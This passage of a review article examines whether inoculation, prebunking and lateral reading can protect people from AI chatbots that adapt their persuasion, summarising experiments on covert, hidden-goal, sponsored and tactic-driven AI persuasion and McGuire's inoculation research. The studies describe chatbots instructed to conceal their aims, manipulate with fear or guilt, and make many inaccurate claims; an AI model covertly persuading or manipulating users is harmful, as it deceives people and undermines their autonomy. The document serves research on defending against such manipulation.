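# Inoculation, prebunking and lateral reading against AI manipulation that adapts to the person

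## What the training is meant to do and how success is measured

Inoculation, prebunking and lateral reading are ways of teaching people to resist misleading persuasion. The first two prepare people before they see a misleading message, and lateral reading helps them check it afterwards. Researchers developed and tested most of this training against messages that are the same for every reader, such as headlines, adverts and social media posts. Conversational AI systems, by contrast, can change what they say as the person replies.

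In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 UK adults to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot for two to six turns, and then rate their support again. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that this was its goal. Average support rose by 12.6 points. At least 98% of participants knew they were talking to an AI, so that knowledge alone did little to protect them. Another group read the chatbot's instructions before the chat, and their support still rose by 6.3 points.

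Whether training would have helped these people depends on what counts as help. Researchers have used several measures, and a method that succeeds on one often fails on another.

### The main terms

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is narrower. It is influence that works by deceiving people, hiding its purpose or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. The UK chatbot was manipulative by this definition, even if every fact it gave was correct, because it was instructed to conceal its aim. An honest newspaper column that changes a reader's mind is persuasive but not manipulative.

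Inoculation builds resistance by warning people about an attack and showing them a weakened, refuted example of it before they encounter it. The name comes from an analogy with vaccines, and the theory comes from William McGuire, who ran experiments on it in the 1960s. For example, a health agency might warn parents that they will soon hear a particular misleading statistic about a vaccine, show them the statistic and explain what is wrong with it.

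Prebunking is any measure against misinformation that people receive before they encounter the misinformation, and inoculation is the main kind. Debunking corrects a falsehood afterwards. One argument for prebunking is that people often go on believing a false claim after it has been corrected. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, note that studies comparing the two have produced conflicting results about which works better.

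Lateral reading means leaving a page or message to check its author and claims against other sources. Someone in the UK chat could have opened a new tab, looked up the campaign behind the chatbot and checked its figures. People don't need to know the argument or the trick in advance to do this, but they do have to step out of the conversation.

An adaptive AI manipulator is an AI system that tries to influence a person by changing what it says in response to their replies, traits or history. Personalisation, which fits a message to data about the recipient, is one form of adaptation. Another is answering the objection someone has just typed, which needs no data about them. Both make training harder, because a trainer who wants to refute an argument in advance has to guess which one will come up, and a person who sees through one argument may get a different one in the next reply. Poonsiriwong,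 Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, add that manipulative replies in a chat are mixed with helpful ones, so users may not know which ones to scrutinise.

### What researchers measure

Many studies of prebunking measure whether people can recognise a manipulation technique. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos, each about one technique, such as scapegoating or emotionally manipulative language. Viewers then judged social media posts, some of which used the technique. The researchers had written the posts, so they knew the right answers. They found that the videos improved recognition in six randomised experiments with 6,464 people and in a field study on YouTube with 22,632.

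In other studies, participants judge whether items are true or false. They typically rate the accuracy of real headlines mixed with false ones that fact-checkers have already rejected. Researchers use the ratings to measure discernment, the ability to tell the two kinds apart.

Studies of AI persuasion mostly measure attitude change. People state their view before and after talking to a chatbot, and the studies report the shift in points on a 0 to 100 scale or in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely people's answers spread, so dividing the shift by it makes studies with different scales comparable. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr equate 6.77 points with 0.25 standard deviations, so one standard deviation in their data is about 27 points, and the 12.6-point shift is a little under half of one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026)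 found that a single overt conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert nudging moved them by 0.034.

Raw before-and-after shifts in opinion can mislead as a measure of persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had a model argue against whichever side a participant started on, except for people near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if no one has argued with them, so some of the shift in a design like this may not be persuasion. Orchinik and Rand say that their raw shifts are not clean estimates of persuasion, but that the comparison between randomly assigned groups cleanly estimates the effect of their warning. The effect of training is likewise better measured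 by the difference between trained and untrained people.

### Why success on one measure does not carry over

People can recognise a manipulative technique without being able to tell whether a claim is true, because true headlines can also use alarming language and false ones can be calm. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people, using true and false headlines with and without emotional manipulation. A video about emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it. The video improved their ability to tell true headlines from false ones only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

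People may also fail to use a skill in a social media feed, where nothing prompts them to look for a technique as a quiz would. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed a video of the same kind to people scrolling through a simulated feed. It reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed contained nothing but artificial posts written for that one task. The effect on sharing disappeared when the feed included real tweets or artificial posts that used other techniques.

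Experiments with chatbots show a similar gap between noticing persuasion and resisting it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that was secretly promoting randomly chosen "sponsored" titles, and 61.2% picked one. When the researchers added a warning and visible labels, accuracy at identifying the promoted books rose from 17.9% to 35.1%. But 55.5% of people still picked a sponsored title, which was not a statistically significant drop.

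An intervention can also reduce compliance without a matching improvement in detection. In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a chatbot worked flattery, brand promotion and other manipulation into ordinary tasks such as planning a trip. Brief alerts at the moment of manipulation cut compliance with the chatbot's suggestions from 71.7% to 53.7%, but people did not flag correspondingly more manipulative turns. People who did better on a standard headline-based misinformation test flagged slightly more turns (a correlation of 0.19) but were not reliably less compliant (−0.07). This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had 150 participants across five groups and the correlations were exploratory. Still, it is a direct reason to doubt that a good score on such a test protects people from manipulation in a chat.

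A simpler reason why people who are good at judging truth can still be persuaded is that a persuader can tell the truth selectively. If a chatbot gives ten accurate facts in favour of a housing policy and leaves out the ten against it, a listener who judges truth perfectly will accept all ten, because they are true, and may well change their mind.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for changing behaviour. Training that halves an AI's effect on attitudes may therefore leave its effect on petition-signing or purchases unchanged.

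### Telling better judgement from more suspicion

If people believe fewer false headlines on a true-or-false test after training, they may have become better at telling true from false, or they may simply have started to doubt true headlines as well. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure these two effects separately.

The theory assumes that every headline strikes a reader as more or less plausible. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but the two sets overlap, so the reader needs a cut-off above which they answer "true". *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory's usual names for the four possible outcomes to misinformation. Calling a true headline true is a hit, and calling it false is a miss. Calling a false headline true is a false alarm, and calling it false is a correct rejection.

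Let H be the share of true items that a person calls true, and F the share of false items that they call true. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d', measures discernment: it is the distance between the average plausibility of true items and that of false items, in standard deviations. The second, c, measures response bias. It is zero when the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages, positive when the person leans towards answering "false", and negative when they lean towards "true". (Some researchers treat false items as the thing to detect. That leaves d' as it is and reverses the sign of c.)

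In an invented example, a group rates 70% of true items and 40% of false items as true before training. The table shows two possible results of a course and the number of wrong answers each would produce in 1,000 items.

| | H | F | d' | c | Errors if half the items are false | Errors if a tenth are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 350 | 310 |
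| After: more suspicious | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 350 | 398 |
| After: better discernment | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.08 | 0.01 | 295 | 299 |

Belief in falsehoods falls by 11 points in both cases, so the two courses would look equally good in a study that tested people only on false items. But in the first case belief in true items also falls by 11 points and d' does not change, which means these people are no better at telling true from false than they were before.

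Many studies subtract F from H, which would also have caught the difference here. This measure becomes unreliable when people grow very suspicious. Someone with the same d' of 0.78 who calls only 5% of false items true will call about 19% of true items true. H minus F falls from 30 points to 14, although the person's ability to tell true from false hasn't changed.

c can also change when people's cut-off stays the same. In the last row of the table, it moves from −0.14 to 0.01 although nobody has become more doubtful of true items. If false items come to seem less plausible, the halfway point shifts, and an unchanged cut-off now lies higher relative to it. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore warn against assuming that a change in response bias means people have moved their cut-off. They also point out that the formulas assume two normal curves of equal width, and they prefer a method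 that compares hits and false alarms across many cut-offs. Their reanalysis found that two inoculation games had only made players more suspicious, but defenders of the games dispute this conclusion.

### What general suspicion costs

The best evidence that a little extra suspicion can do harm comes from *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which pooled 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. Without any training, people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. True news was rated higher in 298 of the 303 results.

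Pfänder and Altay then compared people's errors in rating true and false news. They measured how far ratings of true news fell below the top of the accuracy scale and how far ratings of false news rose above the bottom. The error was larger for true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. People were already erring slightly towards doubt, so training that adds more doubt pushes them further in that direction.

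How much this matters depends on what people read, and Pfänder and Altay point out that most people see far more true news than false news. The last two columns of the table show how the share of false items changes the result. When half the test items are false, the more suspicious group makes exactly as many errors as before, so the course looks useless rather than harmful. When only a tenth are false, errors rise from 310 to 398. Some errors also do more harm than others. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting sound evidence for COVID-19 vaccines does more harm than believing that 5G masts cause the disease.

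The tendency to doubt true news does not appear in every study. Most of the pooled studies used false stories picked out by fact-checkers, which may be easier to reject than average. Three papers instead used recent headlines collected automatically from news outlets. Their results, all from the United States, showed weaker discernment and a bias towards believing too much. People who see many plausible falsehoods may well need to be more suspicious.

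Pfänder and Altay found that people had a substantial bias towards doubt (about 0.58 standard deviations) when news didn't suit their politics, but no clear bias towards doubt when it did. This matters for chatbots that argue against a person's existing view, because people are already inclined to reject accurate information in that situation.

Attitude studies have no ready equivalent of d'. Policy questions rarely have a known correct answer, and someone who moves 12 points after hearing good arguments may have done nothing wrong. A warning that halves that movement could be protecting people from manipulation or making them less open to argument in general. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge the problem and call for work on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical. Researchers could test for this by giving the same training to people who then talk to either a manipulative chatbot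 or an honest one. Good training should reduce the manipulative chatbot's influence and leave the honest one's largely intact.

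## How AI systems adapt their persuasion and how much it gains them

An AI system trying to change someone's mind can answer objections, use personal data, produce more facts when the first ones fail, guess at the person's mood and return to the subject over many weeks. In the largest experiments, personal data added very little to persuasion, though it has attracted much of the public worry. Conversation and a large supply of factual claims added much more, which affects what training should prepare people for.

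### Answering objections

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

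Some participants read a 200-word message written by the AI instead of talking to it. A message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more, a gain of 52%. For GPT-4o the gain was 2.9 points, or 41%. So a short fixed message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4.5. The remaining third can't be attributed entirely to answering objections, because a nine-minute chat also contains far more material than a 200-word message.

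Other research, described in Petrova's *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (2026), found that neither tailored messages nor long exchanges with a chatbot worked better than one basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge contrary results but note that they came from smaller studies, and a three-point difference is easy to miss in a small sample. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that conversations with the models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

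Part of the advantage of conversation may come from how people behave in it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever view the person started with. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many described its opinions as hard-coded. People apparently saw little point in arguing with something they thought couldn't change its mind.

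If this is right, an AI's skill at answering objections only partly explains why conversation persuades people, since they raise fewer objections for it to answer. It would also be a bad sign for training that gives people counterarguments, which help only if people use them, aloud or in their heads.

### Supplying many factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) assigned their models one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Several came from psychology, such as storytelling and moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values). Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing did worse than that instruction alone.

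The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the experimental conditions. Scientific American reports a similar result from a separate study of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which chatbots that didn't back up their arguments with evidence were less persuasive.

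Developers can also train a model specifically to persuade. The better of the two methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for openly available models. The largest gain they report from any such training after a model's initial development is 51%. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their developers had already trained them heavily. Size mattered less than training. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older of those two versions. Safeguards at the large AI companies can't be the only protection, because manipulators can use other models.

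Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o argued from facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. GPT-4.5 was also less accurate when it argued this way, at 56% compared with 70% in one experiment and 72% compared with 82% in another. The most persuasive combination of model, training and strategy moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

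The false claims don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones made no detectable difference. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims. Someone who could spot every false claim would still face most of the AI's persuasive effect.

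### AI against skilled human persuaders

Early comparisons suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies from a search that ended in May 2025 and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between the two. Most of those studies used GPT-3 or GPT-4, and several tested single messages rather than conversations.

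Newer models in longer conversations do much better. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and three universities compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group shifted opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

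| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice and three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Choice of issues and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
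| AI held to human speed and length | | about 9.7 |
| AI | | about 13 |

The coaching tool showed debaters what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader reliably beat the AI. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

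The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is the best evidence that AI's advantage comes from volume, because the researchers changed the volume directly instead of just observing that models that say more persuade more. However, they changed speed and length together, so the result doesn't show which matters more. It is also unclear why volume works. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

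A course that refutes three or four arguments in advance is hard to match against a persuader that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes. Listeners' sense of whether the persuader had lied or made things up also gave them little warning, because it had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

The AI also did better than human persuaders at changing behaviour. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers. The AI used facts about what a donation achieves, whereas general information about an issue did badly in the political-action experiments described earlier. The kind of fact therefore seems to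 matter when the aim is to make someone act.

These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

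### Using manipulative tactics

The most persuasive strategy in these experiments was to give facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests what an AI gains by playing on fear or guilt. It reports nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Some people read one-sided information on cards, and others received it from Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

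The researchers looked for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when they had asked the model to use them and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet the two versions of the model did not differ significantly on any outcome in the policy experiments. Both changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition.

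Results in the other tasks were more mixed. In the investment task, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing leanings, but no better at reversing opposing views or getting people to stake their bonus. In the health task, it reversed more views than either the cards or the version not told to manipulate, which was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views on supplements. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model duller on health topics, and that the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing.

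Individual tactics also predicted success poorly. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on a person's surroundings were more likely to. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These are only correlations and could mislead. For example, if a model used fear mainly when someone was already resisting, fear would look less effective than it is.

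Still, the policy results are a problem for training that teaches people to spot manipulation techniques. A user who knew all eight techniques would have found none of them in more than nine out of ten replies from the model that had only a hidden goal, yet that model persuaded about as well as the other. It was manipulative because of its hidden goal, which doesn't show in any particular sentence.

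The results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the United States. Most of the other experiments on AI persuasion used British or American participants, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

### Using personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of giving models personal data. In one, the model saw the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. The other two also used details such as age, gender and party affiliation in training. On average, personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

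This gain is measured against a chatbot that has no profile of the person but still reads everything they type. If someone mentions that they are a nurse worried about rent, any model can use that in its next reply. So the experiments show that a profile adds little to a conversation, but they don't show that fitting an argument to the listener is useless.

One widely cited figure seems to contradict this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%.

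But that figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters who had no personal data, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of facing GPT-4 instead of a human. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9% over the same humans, a difference that could easily be chance. The original article called the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in September 2026. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7% relative to GPT-4 without it, which is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07).

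The two studies are therefore closer than they look. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 groups, and their interval is wide enough to include no benefit or a very large one. A percentage rise in odds also sounds bigger than a shift in points. The tasks may explain some of the gap too. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so it couldn't make many claims, and choosing the right argument for the listener may have mattered more. Salvi and colleagues also told participants which side to defend, and most kinds of debate in the study strengthened people's support for that side, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues let people start from their own opinions.

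For an ordinary political chat, the 0.43-point estimate is the better guide because it comes from a far larger sample and a like-for-like comparison. It is much less useful for judging persuasion that draws on intimate data, because neither study gave the AI the kind of knowledge a long-used assistant might have, such as a person's debts, illnesses or family quarrels. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues list highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people among the things that still need testing.

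### Inferring a person's state

An AI might also adapt to signals that people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their views. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and adjusted its tone to the state it inferred. Opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position in those conversations than in the other two, on a seven-point scale. People shifted towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

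With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.07 points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sensing, because when the researchers switched it off, they removed the instruction to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The chatbot asked fewer questions when sensing was on, so a more assertive style might have made the difference even if the body signals gave it no useful information. Wei and colleagues had judges compare sample replies beforehand, and the judges rarely saw any adaptation to emotion unless the model had both the signals and the instruction. This shows that the signals changed the replies, but not that the chatbot identified anyone's feelings correctly.

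### Repeated contact over weeks

An assistant that people use every day could gain influence as they come to trust it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had a summary of a detailed questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the person. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to their chatbot, found it more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to these trends, and after the first session people were less receptive to advice from the two personalised chatbots. No group went without a chatbot, so some of the change could reflect growing familiarity with the task.

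None of these chatbots pushed an opinion, so the experiment measured growing trust rather than persuasion. People revealed more about themselves as the days passed, and the number of disclosures rose fastest with the chatbot that remembered them. Repeated contact could therefore supply the intimate data that the persuasion experiments lacked. However, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people's convictions tended to stay near their starting point even after repeated exposure to AI arguments.

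The strongest evidence against the idea that a trusted assistant can quietly change minds comes from the field experiment on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a custom-built assistant. After four weeks of normal use, some of the assistants began arguing against their user's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

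The effect was small partly because many treated users never encountered the message. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic that bears on jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of treated users had encountered it. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to the platform. Even so, 40% of treated users never encountered the topic, and the assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

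The rarity of the covert mentions explains only part of the result. Being in the treated group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If those people had been persuaded as much as people in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, roughly five times the observed effect. The estimated effect on the people reached is 0.068 standard deviations. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect showed no sign of building up over the weeks, and people whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded.

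In a side test before the main experiment, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, so the topic was certain to come up. For some users, the assistant had similar instructions to favour one side. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Covert persuasion also made users slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. If the company running the assistant had it argue more often or more forcefully, users would be more likely to notice.

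The experiment could overstate or understate the effect of covert persuasion elsewhere. Basic income is a low-profile issue on which opinions should be fairly easy to move, so covert persuasion might do even worse in a heated election. But the researchers told the assistant to be subtle and to raise the subject no more than once in a relevant session, and they changed only its instructions rather than training it to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content. A slant spread across many topics might work differently from a campaign on one policy. Even an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, if real, could matter in a close election when millions of people use the same assistant.

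The results suggest that protection matters most in conversations that are already about the disputed subject. In politics, these seem to be uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Campaigns can start such conversations, but they first have to get people's attention, which Simon (2026) argues is the harder part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with about $100 for traditional methods, which is a smaller saving than one might expect given how many people AI can talk to at once.

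Shopping is different because the user always raises the subject, as people did in the e-book experiment described earlier. Anyone who asks an assistant which fund to buy or which supplement to take gives it the same chance to persuade them.

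## Refuting particular arguments in advance

Issue-based inoculation refutes particular claims on one topic before people meet them. McGuire's original version works in four steps. One of his examples, from *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961), shows these steps by defending the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year.

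The message opens with a threat, the warning that people occasionally hear misguided attacks on this obviously true belief. It then mentions a counterargument in weakened form, that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and refutes it with a paragraph of factual material. Later, the person reads the real attack, an authoritative-sounding message that makes the same argument at full strength.

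The threat motivates people to prepare a defence, and the refutation provides material for it. McGuire thought people lack both for beliefs they never hear questioned. They avoid counterarguments, so they stay confident but get no practice in answering them. He compared them to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no resistance to disease.

For this reason he ran his experiments on "cultural truisms", beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares and hardly anyone attacks. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a master's thesis that reviews the early research, reports that at least 75% of the students McGuire surveyed chose the highest point on a 15-point scale for his truisms. These included the beliefs that people should brush their teeth after every meal and that mental illness is not contagious.

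### McGuire's experiments

In the first experiment, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis compared a supportive defence, which gave students only arguments for the belief, with a refutational defence, which gave them counterarguments and refuted them. The attack came two days later and used those same counterarguments. According to Vinson, average belief was 12.6 out of 15 without any attack and 6.6 after an attack with no defence. Students given the supportive defence ended at 7.4, which was not significantly better than having no defence, and those given the refutational defence ended at about 10.3.

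Reading a defence worked better for students than having to write one. With the refutational defence, readers ended at about 11.3 and writers at about 9.3. The writers may have had too little to say. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, notes that about half of those who wrote without an outline produced one defensive argument or none, while those with an outline mostly reworded it.

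In the experiment with the check-up messages, McGuire tested what happens when an attack uses arguments that were not covered in the defence. He told 168 students at the University of Illinois that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking, and had them underline the main point of each paragraph they read. He prepared two pairs of counterarguments against each belief. For example, a student might read refutations of the claims that check-ups swamp facilities and hinder medical specialisation. The attack that followed might use those same claims, or it might use the other pair, that check-ups encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next appointment.

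The table shows average belief when the attack followed immediately after the defence. With neither defence nor attack, the average was 12.44.

| Defence | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with different arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Reading only refutations protected students almost completely against the arguments refuted, but not at all against other arguments. When students also read arguments in favour of the belief, they resisted both kinds of argument about equally well.

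A trainer who surveyed people straight after the lesson could easily pick the wrong method. The supportive defence raised average belief to 13.48 before any attack, higher than any other defence did, but it gave little protection once the attack came.

McGuire and Papageorgis also tested the threat on its own by warning some students that an attack was coming. Vinson reports that average belief after the attack was 11.67 with the warning and 10.93 without it. The whole gain came from students who had a supportive defence, which contains no threat. The warning did not help students who had read refuted counterarguments, who already knew that their belief was open to attack.

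### Replication and the wider evidence

McGuire's early papers reported too few statistics for anyone to calculate the size of his effects properly. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeated the first experiment with 679 Dutch students, using a plan published in advance. The students read about two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great benefit and that investing in education is important. Two to seven days later, they read an attack on each.

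Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those with a supportive defence and 2.22 among those with no defence. However, the inoculated students had started slightly lower, perhaps because they had just read arguments against the belief. After the attack they were 0.60 points above the students with no defence, which is less than the 0.82-point difference between the two groups' falls. Inoculation clearly reduced the fall on education, but on antibiotics its advantage over no defence could have been chance. Fransen and colleagues had reused McGuire's 60-year-old text on antibiotics, which they suspect had become less convincing.

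The broadest summary of the older research is a meta-analysis of 54 tests by John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010). Inoculation protected people better than either no treatment or supportive messages. The effect sizes, as quoted by Fransen and colleagues, convert to a little over 0.4 standard deviations and about 0.2, respectively. The meta-analysis includes none of McGuire's own experiments, because of the missing statistics, so it independently supports his main finding. It gives less support to his explanation, because it found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened. That could mean threat matters less than McGuire believed, or that a refuted counterargument already makes people feel as threatened as they need to be.

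Most political questions are not truisms, and McGuire doubted that his results would carry over to controversial beliefs. People who know a belief is disputed already have a reason to defend it, so McGuire expected supportive arguments to work better for such beliefs. Later research partly confirms this. Vinson describes an experiment by Pryor and Steinfatt in which supportive arguments alone protected beliefs that people held strongly or fairly strongly. On issues where people were close to neutral, supportive arguments failed but refutation still worked.

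Truisms can stop being widely accepted. When Fransen and colleagues surveyed 56 students beforehand, none of McGuire's original beliefs reached the average of 13 out of 15 that they required of a truism. One of his truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to detect tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend for the general population. Inoculation would have helped his students hold on to that belief against good arguments as well as bad ones. The method makes whatever belief the trainer chooses harder to change, so its value depends on that choice.

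### Umbrella protection

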